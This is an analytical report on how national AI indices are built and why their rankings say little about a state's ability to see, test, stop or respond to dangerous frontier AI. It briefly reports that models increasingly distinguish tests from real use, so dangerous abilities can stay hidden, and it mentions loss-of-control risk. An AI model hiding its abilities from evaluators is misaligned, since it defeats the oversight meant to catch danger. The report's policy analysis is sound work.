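# National AI governance indices and catastrophic risk: what the rankings measure and what they leave out

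## What national AI indices are, and what controlling catastrophic risk requires

A national AI index is a score that ranks countries on some aspect of artificial intelligence, such as how ready a government is to use it, how much research and investment a country hosts, or how well its laws protect people. Statisticians call such a score a composite indicator because it combines many measurements into one number. Oxford Insights (2019), the British consultancy that produces one of the best-known indices, dates the first index of government AI readiness to 2017 in its *2019 Government AI Readiness Index*. In late 2025, *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven leading AI indices. New ones continue to appear. In July 2026, *Report ranks nation second after US* (China Daily, 2026) covered a new global AI governance index that placed China just behind the United States.

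Governments and their media cite these ranks as evidence of achievement. *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (Arab News, 2025) presented the country's first place in the Middle East and North Africa on the Oxford Insights index as a sign of rapid progress. A reader could easily also take a high rank to mean that a country has AI under control, including its worst dangers. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the score is calculated and what controlling those dangers would require.

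### How an index is made

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is the standard guide to building an index. It was produced by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, with the European Commission's research centre. The handbook describes ten steps. In three of them, the builder produces the number by choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, and then weighting and combining them.

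An indicator is a single measurement, such as the number of AI papers a country publishes in a year or whether it has a data protection law. Builders usually group indicators into dimensions, and dimensions into pillars. When the data they want don't exist, they use a proxy, which is something easier to observe that should rise and fall with what they want to measure. The handbook advises builders to start from what is desirable to measure rather than from what data are available, and warns that leaving out aspects of performance that are hard to measure can produce bad policy. That warning matters here because a government's ability to halt a dangerous AI project is harder to measure than the number of internet connections in a country.

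An index may combine a count of papers with a yes or no for whether a law exists, so its builder has to convert both to one scale. A common method, min-max, takes a country's value, subtracts the lowest value in the sample, and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest. The worst country then gets 0 and the best gets 1 (or 100). A score of 100 therefore means "best in this group", and the best may still be inadequate. If one government employed three people to test AI models and every other government employed none, the government with three testers would score 100 on model testing.

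Builders of an index must next choose weights, which the handbook describes as "essentially value judgements". Most weight everything equally, which is also a value judgement. If every indicator counts the same, a dimension with ten indicators outweighs a dimension with two. The handbook illustrates the effect of weighting with an older United Nations index of technological achievement, built from eight indicators. Using the same data, South Korea ranked fifth among 23 countries with equal weights and second when the weights came from evaluators comparing the indicators in pairs, a method that gave more weight to technology exports and university enrolment.

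Index builders usually combine the indicators in a weighted average, which lets a high score on one item make up for a low score on another. This property is called compensability. For example, a country could offset a low score for its power to halt a dangerous model with high scores for its AI strategy, data law and technical workforce.

| | Strategy | Data law | Workforce | Power to halt | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
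|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| Country B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The two countries tie on an ordinary average, although Country A could do almost nothing in an emergency. A geometric average, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalizes the weak score more and lowers Country A to 52, but high scores still partly offset the low one. The OECD handbook describes both kinds of average as unsuitable when a gain on one goal should never offset a loss on another, and points to methods that allow no such offsetting.

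An index builder can get all of this arithmetic right and still produce a misleading score. Construct validity is whether a score measures what its readers think it measures. Suppose an official wants to know how well towns can put out fires, and ranks them by the length of their published fire plans. A town with a 200-page plan and no fire engine would rank above a town with two engines and no plan. Because the page counts are accurate, the ranking is a good measure of how much planning towns write down, but it doesn't measure how well they fight fires. An index can therefore be valid for one purpose and useless for another, depending on how readers interpret the score.

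### The main indices

Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, sorts the field into indices about developing and adopting AI and indices about governing it responsibly, with a few that cover both. These are the ones that matter most here, along with a policy database that people often use beside them:

- **Government AI Readiness Index** (Oxford Insights, 195 countries). Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the 2025 edition, ask to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public".
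- **AI Preparedness Index** (International Monetary Fund, 174 countries). The fund wants to know whether a country has the infrastructure, skills, innovation and legal framework to adopt AI and adapt to it.
- **Global AI Vibrancy Tool** (Stanford University, 36 countries). Stanford compares how much AI activity each country has, from research papers to private investment.
- **Global AI Index** (the news company Tortoise Media, 83 countries). Tortoise ranks countries on investment, innovation and implementation.
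- **OECD.AI** (OECD). This is an online database of national AI policies. It gives no overall score and no rank.
- **Global Index on Responsible AI** (Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, 135 countries). Its second edition, which the Global Center on AI Governance announced in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, measures progress towards AI that respects human rights.
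- **AGILE Index** (a research group in Beijing, 40 countries in 2025). The first edition of the *AGILE Index* (2025) rests on the principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development.
- **Global Index for AI Safety** (an offshoot of AGILE). Its builders ask how ready countries are to keep AI safe, which makes it the closest of the group to the subject of catastrophe.

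### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest international reference on the dangers of advanced AI. It draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. A model that met this definition last year may therefore no longer qualify. A frontier developer is a company or institution that trains frontier models.

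Risk, in their usage, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and they divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, from fraud to cyberattacks to biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions run from false medical advice to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.
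- Systemic risks arise from widespread use across society, such as disruption of the labour market. (The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning, closer to large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

Catastrophic risk, or tail risk, is the rare and extreme end of this range, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help or a severe loss of control. Most of the harm in the three groups is far more common and far smaller. Fraud and bad advice matter a great deal to the people they hurt, but a government might handle them well and still have no defence against a catastrophe.

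Experts disagree about how likely catastrophic AI outcomes are. There is some direct evidence on weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Experts disagree more about loss of control. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The rarity of such events also makes it hard to score countries, because a state that has had no AI catastrophe may be well governed or just lucky.

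### Four things a state would have to be able to do

An index says something about a state's control of catastrophic risk if it measures whether that state can:

1. see what frontier developers are doing;
2. test their models;
3. restrict or stop them;
4. respond when something goes wrong.

Each of these addresses a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues describe. Governments struggle to see what developers are doing because developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. A government that depends on press releases will learn about a model when the public does, and may never learn about one that a company uses only internally. It needs a legal right to information and staff who can interpret it.

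Results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, a problem the same report calls the evaluation gap. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release. A state that wants to check a developer's claims therefore needs its own specialists and computing power, as well as early access to the model. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, though some now go by other names.

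The power to restrict or stop a developer depends heavily on when an authority can use it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after that, and users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. An authority that may act only after release can do very little about such a model. Company promises are a weak substitute for the power to intervene. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they would manage risks as their models improved, but most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

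Response matters because the other measures will sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Building it includes strengthening critical infrastructure and creating institutions that can deal with unfamiliar threats. A country needs this ability even if it has no AI companies.

The first three abilities depend on one another. A regulator's power to halt a model is of little use if nobody can tell which model is dangerous, and excellent testing prevents little if no official can act on the findings. Averaging the four would hide such a gap, as it did for Country A. All four are also capacities, and a government may have all of them and choose not to use them.

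### Why an average over 195 countries may say little

Few countries host frontier developers, mainly because of the resources required. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated. Iida and colleagues expect a sharper divide between a "handful" of nations that make cutting-edge models and the many that manage the effects. Of the twelve language systems listed as examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eight come from developers in the United States or China, and the other four from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. Not all twelve were at the frontier, so probably fewer than six countries host frontier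 developers.

Policy-making has spread much more widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that more than half of newly adopted national AI strategies came from developing countries new to the field. An index that weights every country equally will count all of this activity, and its global average can stop reflecting the level of danger.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two of 195 countries host frontier developers, and that each scores 60 on some measure of oversight. If both abolish their oversight and fall to 0, the world average drops by about 0.6 points. But if the other 193 countries each gain one point that year, perhaps by publishing a strategy, the average rises overall. The same happens with 135 countries. The average would suggest that the world had become slightly safer, even though nobody was still overseeing the companies that build the most dangerous systems.

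Countries without frontier AI developers still matter. Someone can misuse a model anywhere, open-weight models run wherever there is suitable hardware, and an accident in one country can affect others. But these countries can contribute mostly by responding when something goes wrong, and by using whatever bargaining power they have over companies that want to sell to them. Some index builders could reflect this by giving more weight to the countries where frontier AI is made.

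### What readers may infer

Most of these indices were not designed to measure catastrophic risk, so it would be unfair to call them failures for measuring it badly. Oxford Insights began in 2017 by asking how well placed governments were to benefit from AI. One of the six pillars of its current index, Resilience, includes preparing for new risks to national safety and security, but that is a small part of a framework with 69 indicators. The Global Index on Responsible AI is about human rights, and the International Monetary Fund's index is about economic adjustment.

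According to Levy Yeyati, governments and international organisations use index scores to allocate budgets, design strategies and build reputations, and some countries "invest for the index", spending on whatever raises their rank. A minister who cites a high readiness rank to argue that the civil service can put AI to work is using the index as its builders intended. The minister might also cite the rank to reassure parliament that the state could find and stop a dangerous model, but it can support that claim only if some of the index's indicators measure those abilities.

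## Readiness and capability scores built from statistics

A minister who quotes a readiness rank to parliament is probably using the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights. This index and those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Stanford and Tortoise all combine many statistics, such as counts of patents, supercomputers or broadband lines. A country's score on all four rises when it gets better at building or using AI. How far the scores also reflect an ability to control AI depends on which indicators each index includes and how it weights them.

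### The Government AI Readiness Index

Until 2024, Oxford Insights asked how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues widened the question to public benefit as a whole, because governments also buy and develop AI and promote it in sectors such as health and education. They also included risk in the index, arguing that good outcomes are not inevitable, so a ready government has to limit the harm AI does.

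The scoring method changed too. *Data Critique*, a project page at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the 2024 score as a plain average of three pillars (government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure), with equal weights throughout. The 2025 edition groups its indicators into 14 dimensions and six pillars, and weights the pillars unequally. The main report does not print these weights, but readers can calculate them from the printed scores. The weights below reproduce the printed totals to within 0.01 of a point for 14 of 16 countries. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, whose printed totals seem to be out of date.

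| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | US score | Points towards US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national AI policy, with resources and international cooperation behind it | 10% | 92.50 | 9.25 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, technical infrastructure and data | 25% | 91.77 | 22.94 |
| Governance | Principles and rules for developing and using AI | 15% | 82.50 | 12.38 |
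| Public Sector Adoption | The government's own use of AI and digital services | 15% | 92.87 | 13.93 |
| Development and Diffusion | The AI industry, skilled workers, and the spread of AI through the economy | 25% | 88.16 | 22.04 |
| Resilience | Handling AI's social, economic, environmental and security effects | 10% | 78.28 | 7.83 |

The points add up to 88.37, against a published total of 88.36. AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion each make up 25% of the weighting, and Resilience makes up 10%. One extra point for infrastructure therefore raises a country's total as much as two and a half extra points for resilience.

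Readers should also check which version of the index they have, because in January 2026 Oxford Insights replaced its December 2025 report, which contained incorrect scores and rankings that newspapers had already reported. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) put the country 49th with a score of 57.76. In the corrected table it is 43rd, and its pillar scores give a total of about 60.5. South Korea moved from 8th to 5th, and China from 6th to 8th. Some December figures seem to remain in the January text, which still has the Philippines up seven places. It also gives Australia a total of 73.11, less than Canada's 74.66, although Australia ranks three places higher. Using the weights above, Australia scores 75.73, which fits its rank. Scores near the top are also very close (about 0.2 points separate Norway, Denmark and Canada), so a small correction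 can change the order.

If the United States scored zero on everything under Resilience, the worst possible result for managing AI's dangers, it would lose 7.83 points and still rank second in the world with about 80.5, between France (80.81) and the United Kingdom (77.75). With equal weights, its average would fall further, from 87.7 to 74.6, about the same as Saudi Arabia's 74.8. It would then rank 15th, which is still in the top tenth.

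The data already include milder cases of this. The United Arab Emirates scores 43 for Resilience, below the world average of 48, but still ranks 19th out of 195, helped by the fifth-highest infrastructure score. Denmark has the highest Resilience score, at 90, and ranks 11th.

### How much of the index concerns frontier risk

Any measure of catastrophic risk in the index should appear under Governance or Resilience. Iida and colleagues define Governance by whether a government has clear principles for AI, applies them in its own offices, and gives businesses a workable environment for complying with rules. As evidence, their regional chapters include findings such as that 14 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa were drafting AI ethics principles and only one, Namibia, had published a set. They also deliberately accommodate governments that prefer soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary programmes,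 to legislation. That is reasonable for an index that has to be fair to 195 political systems, but it means that a high Governance score does not necessarily mean any official can order a company to stop.

The US, for example, scores 82.50 for Governance, although Iida and colleagues report that American policy has shifted away from ethical safeguards and towards keeping a competitive edge. Their North American chapter also describes a California law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to monitor risks and be open about them, with fines of up to $1 million. This law is the closest the chapter comes to the control of frontier AI, but it is a state law, and the index scores national governments.

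Resilience is more promising because at least one item in it, membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, appears to bear directly on frontier AI. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's relatively good Resilience rank to Australia and New Zealand having both joined the network and set up their own institutes. Kenya, the only member in Sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 68th overall but 18th for Resilience, ahead of Canada, Sweden and Switzerland.

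Membership is some evidence of readiness, but not much. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a meeting in Vancouver where members, including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Commission, worked to advance the science of AI safety. A country that sends people to such a meeting has at least assigned someone to study dangerous models. But membership is a yes-or-no measure, so an institute with a hundred engineers and early access to unreleased models would score the same as an office with three staff and no access.

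National strategies provide the other visible evidence. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 13 countries promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks, and four of them set out a detailed method for assessing those risks. The second number is more informative because officials can apply a method, but neither number measures whether anyone has done so.

All of this falls under the Resilience pillar, which is worth 10% of the total. If a third of that pillar concerned severe security risks, which is only a guess, those risks would make up about 3% of a country's score.

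### The IMF, Stanford and Tortoise indices

The IMF's index measures readiness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it. The method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, warns that several indicators rest on people's perceptions, so readers should use the scores to find areas for improvement and not to rank countries. The Indian broadcaster NDTV still reported them as ranks, with India 72nd out of 174. On a scale from 0 to 1, Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77. Denmark is not a centre of frontier development, so its higher score than the United States suggests that the index does measure adoption.

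The score is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, and regulation. Each dimension is a simple average of its own indicators, so an indicator's weight depends on how many are in its dimension. Digital infrastructure has ten of the 29 indicators, so the number of fixed telephone lines per 100 people accounts for a tenth of a quarter, or 2.5%, of a country's score.

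Regulation makes up a quarter of the score and is based on perceptions of how well the law adapts to digital business models, how effective the government is, and how far citizens can hold it to account. None of these items is about AI law. The first could even rise when lawmakers clear the way for new products faster. The IMF is right to include the general quality of a government, which matters in an emergency, but a country could score highly on regulation even if none of its officials had ever examined an AI model.

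Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. It scales each indicator from 0 to 100 with the min-max method, then takes weighted averages within pillars and then across them. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the median became the default. Users can set their own weights with sliders.

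Of the eight pillars, Responsible AI is where a reader would most naturally look for a measure of safety. It consists of six counts of papers on responsible-AI topics that a country's researchers submitted to six academic conferences. Setting its slider to 10 and every other slider to 0 would therefore rank countries by conference papers. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that such counts don't fully represent how responsible a country is, and they gave the pillar a lower weight because the data were limited. The counts give some indication of where safety researchers work, but they also tend to grow with the size of a country's research community, so they partly measure AI capability.

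The same team fills gaps in the data with the median for all countries. This is sensible when comparing AI industries, but it would be a mistake in a safety index, because a government that disclosed nothing about its testing would get the same mark as an average government that disclosed everything.

Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and cut the number of indicators. There are now 23, in seven pillars, according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The United States scored 78.60 in that edition, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. The 2024 edition gave the United States 70.06 and China 40.17. Because so many indicators were removed, the wider gap between the two countries may be due to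 the new method as much as to real changes in either country.

Tortoise's Global AI Index has the most indicators of the four. In their comparison of rival tools, Fattorini and colleagues list 122, under three headings. They note that the index includes broad measures such as total public spending on research and development, and that Tortoise does not publish the underlying data. Outsiders therefore can't easily calculate how much any one indicator contributes to the score.

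Two newer indices are broadly similar. In February, the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index alongside its policy database. The index measures national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the OECD's AI recommendation, using 28 indicators by the OECD's count, all specific to AI. Later in the year, WITSA, an international alliance of technology industry associations, released a Global AI Index that gives 105 economies an Ecosystem Development Score and is unrelated to Tortoise's index of the same name.

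### Why faster development raises a score

A frontier developer could raise $20 billion, build a large data centre, patent some of its methods and release three powerful models within a year, while skipping most of its safety tests to move quickly.

On Stanford's 2024 list, 13 of the 42 indicators directly count patents, AI models and their offshoots, investment, newly funded companies or computing power. They would make up 31% of the score if all indicators had equal weight, though the true share depends on the default weights. Most of the 13 would rise, and others, such as hiring and job postings, probably would too. No indicator would fall because of the missing safety tests. Research and development, the economy and infrastructure together supply about two-thirds of the list. One indicator counts openly released foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build,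 so a country gets credit for releases that people worried about the misuse of open-weight models may see as a risk.

In the Oxford Insights index, the two pillars that would benefit most make up 50% of the total score. That is an upper limit on the effect, because the pillars also cover data, skills and ordinary business use of AI. The equivalent share was two thirds in the 2024 edition, when the technology sector and data and infrastructure were two of three equal pillars. The IMF's score would hardly change, because only two of its indicators respond to this kind of work. These are research spending and a measure of publications and patents in new technologies, and together they make up about 8% of the score. The share for Tortoise is unknown, but investment and innovation are two of its three headings.

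The weights also allow a country to offset a loss of safety with gains elsewhere. If the United States raised its scores for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion to 100, its total would rise by about 5 points. Its Resilience score could then fall from 78 to 28, roughly Armenia's current score, and its total would be back where it is now.

Under min-max scaling, a country's score depends on the highest and lowest values in the group as well as its own. Suppose one country invests $100 billion, another invests $10 billion, and the lowest invests nothing. The first scores 100 and the second 10. If the leader doubles its spending, it still scores 100, but the second country drops to 5 even though its spending hasn't changed. So when the leader speeds up, other countries' scores can fall, which would give a government that cared about its score a reason to speed up too.

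### Whether a state must be able to build AI in order to oversee it

Defenders of readiness scores reasonably reply that a state cannot regulate AI without skilled officials, reliable data and working infrastructure. Testing a frontier model takes people who understand it and hardware to run it on, and enforcing rules takes a functioning civil service. Drawing on the index, CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* reports that many governments struggle to recruit and keep AI specialists, which limits their ability to commission, oversee and evaluate AI systems and makes them more dependent on vendors. On this view, a low score is a sign that a country may be unable to enforce its AI laws.

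The readiness ranks suggest that countries with AI expertise are the ones that set up institutes to study its dangers. The Australian department and Iida and colleagues show that at least eight countries belong to the safety-institute network: France, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Kenya. The first six all rank in the top 15 for readiness. Membership probably raises their scores a little, but a pillar worth 10% can't explain a pattern that strong.

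A government that hosts the industry also has some power over it, because it can inspect data centres on its territory and bind companies under its own law. The scores have practical uses besides ranking. World Bank researchers have compared IMF scores with what each country's economic structure would predict, to find countries that do better than expected and learn how they did it.

Capability is probably necessary for serious oversight of frontier AI, at least in the countries where companies build it, but it may not be sufficient. Two countries could have identical companies, universities and data centres, while only one has a public agency that employs 200 engineers, has a legal right to inspect every frontier developer, and can halt a training run. For anyone worried about catastrophe, that agency would be the most important difference between them.

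The two countries' IMF scores might be identical. On Stanford's tool they might differ by one law, which would count the same as any other AI law. On the Oxford Insights index, the first country would probably score somewhat higher on two pillars that together make up a quarter of the total. The second country could then overtake it if its AI industry doubled in size, even if nobody oversaw that industry.

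Some resources serve both purposes. An engineer who can train a frontier model can probably also test one, and the same chips can be used for either job. Which purpose they serve depends on who employs the engineer and who controls the chips. Iida and colleagues define AI infrastructure as computing power that "the government and other actors" can rely on, so a private data centre counts whether or not any regulator may use it. A booming industry could weaken a public institute by hiring away its staff.

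Public Sector Adoption comes closer to measuring the state itself. Estonia has the world's highest score on it, 99.63, and a government that runs good digital services clearly has competent technical staff who can buy software, connect databases and keep a service running. Testing whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon takes different skills, and Estonia's score doesn't show whether anyone in its government has them.

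The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. The main concern in Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, an account of this year's *International AI Safety Report*, is that frontier systems are improving faster than regulation, testing and risk management. If that is right, a reader needs to know the gap between what developers can do and what governments can oversee. An index that adds the two together will rise when developers' capabilities grow faster than oversight, even though the gap has widened.

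### What the scores cover of the four abilities

The indices barely measure the first ability, seeing what frontier developers are doing. The Oxford Insights index comes closest when it counts a national strategy's promise to monitor risks, but a government can make that promise without any right to a developer's internal information. The IMF and Stanford indices have no such indicator.

Membership of the safety-institute network is some evidence that a state can test AI models, and it would be stronger evidence if the index also recorded each institute's staff, computing power and access to models. Stanford's count of conference papers shows that a country has people who study responsible AI, but most of them may work for universities or AI developers, where the state can't direct them.

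The largest gap in these scores is the lack of a measure of whether authorities can stop a developer. Governance scores, Stanford's count of AI laws and the IMF's survey of legal adaptability all partly cover regulation, but none distinguishes a law that lets an authority block a dangerous model before release from one that sets up an advisory committee. Tortoise's three headings don't include regulation.

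These indices are most useful for judging how well a country could respond to a catastrophe, particularly for the many countries with no frontier developers. The IMF includes government effectiveness and the number of secure internet servers, both of which would matter in a large cyberattack. The Resilience pillar is the best single measure of response in the group, and a finance minister in Kenya or Jamaica could learn more from it than from the overall rank. But it combines preparation for job losses and preparation for an attack on the power grid into one score, so a country could do well by retraining office workers and still have no plan for a week without electricity.

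## Counting laws, strategies and mentions of AI

Readiness indices barely cover what a government may legally do to an AI developer. Other organisations collect evidence closer to that subject by recording national AI policies, counting AI laws, or searching parliamentary records for the words "artificial intelligence". Index builders like these collections because they cover many countries and cost little to use. A law can also give a state the right to inspect, test or stop a developer, which a patent can't. A count of laws therefore looks like a better measure of control than a count of patents, though how much better depends on what the count includes.

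### The OECD's policy database

The OECD's AI policy observatory, OECD.AI, has surveyed governments about their AI policies since 2019. Governments appoint representatives, called national contact points, who add new policies and update old ones. The survey covers the bodies that coordinate AI policy, the initiatives that carry out the OECD's AI recommendations, and measures on ethical problems such as safety and accountability. The contact points label each entry with at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or an AI regulation, give its budget, and say whether anyone has evaluated it.

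Under the February 2023 guidance, a contact point may enter a data protection law or a quantum computing initiative as long as it mentions AI.

In 2025 the OECD replaced the database with its Policy Navigator, which started with over 1,300 initiatives. In 2026, the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* put the number at 2,297. The count rose by about three quarters in about a year, partly because the OECD searched for missing initiatives and uploaded them before releasing the toolkit, which helps officials find examples of policies from other countries. Governments probably adopted new policies more slowly than the count rose.

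New entries appear on the site immediately. OECD analysts and contact points review them, and the contact points validate their data twice a year, but the OECD does not check whether the initiatives are effective. Some errors also remain after review. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* had to leave out blank and duplicate entries, including a second copy of Argentina's national AI plan.

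Officials who helped design the toolkit asked not to be graded against a single standard, so its questionnaire avoids numerical scales. Other organisations reuse the Navigator's data. The consultancy Oxera built its *AI Policy Map* (2026) mainly from the Navigator and added missing policies by hand. This was feasible because the map covers only the UK and the European Economic Area, whose rules Oxera knows well. Someone counting entries for 80 jurisdictions would struggle to find the gaps, and a country could look better governed only because its contact point was more diligent or less busy.

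Counts of national strategies have a similar weakness. Stanford HAI builds its map of strategies on data from Oxford Insights, so the two sources can't confirm each other. Stanford HAI warns that the map shows what governments have published and should be read as a sign of intent, not progress.

### The incident monitor

The OECD also tracks harm from AI. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

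The monitor relies on news reports. A service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model filters out the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles as a check. Another model then reads three of the articles and fills in details such as the severity of the harm and the country where it happened. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and around 30. It does not independently verify the reports.

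Trends in the data also need careful interpretation. News that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so a long scandal may count several times. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older method, which included scoring how negative an article's first five sentences were. The OECD is reclassifying the old entries, but until it finishes, a jump around that date may only reflect the change in method.

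The monitor's totals would make a poor score for governance, though it is an obvious source for measuring harm by country. A country with a free press will report more incidents than one with censorship. If a criminal in Brazil misused a model built in California, the event would count towards Brazil's total. If a frontier developer nearly lost control of a model and told nobody, the event would not count towards any country's total. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more cautiously, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking how media attention shifts between them.

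### The OECD's score for AI in government

The OECD does score countries in its Digital Government Index, which has a component on how prepared central governments are to use AI themselves. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) lists what this component covers: strategies for AI in government, oversight and ethics bodies, openness about algorithms, and how widely officials use AI. Estonia, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom do consistently well, and France has every item on the list.

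Governments supply the answers through a survey. Germany and the United States didn't take part in the 2025 round, and China isn't an OECD member. The component therefore has no 2025 score for the United States or China, the two countries that build most frontier models.

The detailed answers are more useful than the scores because they show how few governments go beyond general commitments. All 36 OECD countries with data have at least one safeguard on their own use of AI, and 30 have an institution responsible for governing it. But only 14 require a risk assessment before officials start using a system, and only 11 audit systems afterwards. If rich governments rarely audit the AI they use themselves, over which they have full authority, it seems unwise to assume that they can audit a private developer's. France's full marks don't show whether it could, since the questions cover public administration,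 not companies.

### Stanford's count of AI laws

For laws, the usual source is Stanford's AI Index. Its two latest editions give very different totals for some countries.

| Country | Laws 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
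| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

The newer edition covers an extra year, so a country's total should fall only if it repealed laws. Russia's total fell by 15, and its rank went from joint second in the world to joint seventh in the G20 group of large economies. Its parliament is unlikely to have repealed three quarters of its AI laws between the two editions.

Stanford HAI changed how it counts AI laws between the 2025 and 2026 editions of its index. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), researchers searched the full text of laws in 116 places for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI worked with Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, and covered only the G20. An AI agent now searches legislative websites for a longer list of terms. Google's Gemini model then classifies each document as AI legislation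 or not and extracts supporting passages, and Stanford's team checks the results. The new filter probably removes laws that mention AI only in passing, which would be an improvement, but it also means that a country's totals in the two editions are not comparable.

A large bill with many AI provisions counts as one law, so the totals may understate how much countries legislate on AI. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the counts, repeats this warning and adds that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

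The choice of what counts as a law causes bigger distortions. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, but the list doesn't include the EU, so the Act adds nothing to the totals for France, Germany or Italy. China has one law on the list. Its mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content, finalised in 2025, aren't counted because they came from ministries and agencies, not the legislature. American state laws are in a separate table, so California's statute on frontier developers isn't among the 25 laws counted for the United States.

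### Mentions in parliament

Stanford's team has also counted mentions of AI in legislatures. The 2026 edition has no table of these mentions, so the latest figures are for 2024, when there were 1,889 across 75 places. Spain had the most, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123.

The researchers searched parliamentary minutes for "artificial intelligence" and counted each session once, however often the phrase came up. A question about AI in schools therefore counted as much as a full day's debate on human extinction. China's National People's Congress doesn't publish full proceedings, so the researchers could search only the premier's annual report to it, and China could score at most one mention a year.

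These figures also depend on the edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 2,175 mentions for 2023. The next year's edition, after an adjustment to the method and what the team called minor differences, gave 1,557 for the same year, 28% lower.

Stanford's researchers found that countries whose parliaments mention AI more often tend to pass more AI laws, with exceptions such as Belgium, Portugal and Russia. But this only links two counts, and neither measures what the laws do.

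### One frontier law against ten narrow ones

Suppose Country A has passed one AI law. It requires frontier developers to tell a regulator what they are training, lets the regulator test models before release and block dangerous ones, and sets up an emergency team for serious incidents. Country B has passed ten AI laws. They ban sexual deepfakes, require labels on political adverts, fund AI research, add AI to the school curriculum, give start-ups a tax credit, create an advisory committee, and regulate chatbots for children, hiring software, driverless lorries and facial recognition.

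If the lowest country in the sample has no AI laws and Country B has the most, min-max scaling gives B a score of 100 and A a score of 10, even though A has a legal basis for all four abilities that matter for catastrophic risk and B has none. Country A could overtake B by splitting its statute into 11 short acts without changing its content. A would then score 100, and B would drop to 91. A could also raise its count from one to two by repealing its statute and passing two laws that subsidise data centres.

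Country B's laws may still be good. Deepfakes and unfair hiring software hurt far more people today than frontier models do, and a parliament that has already passed ten AI laws might be better at writing one on frontier safety.

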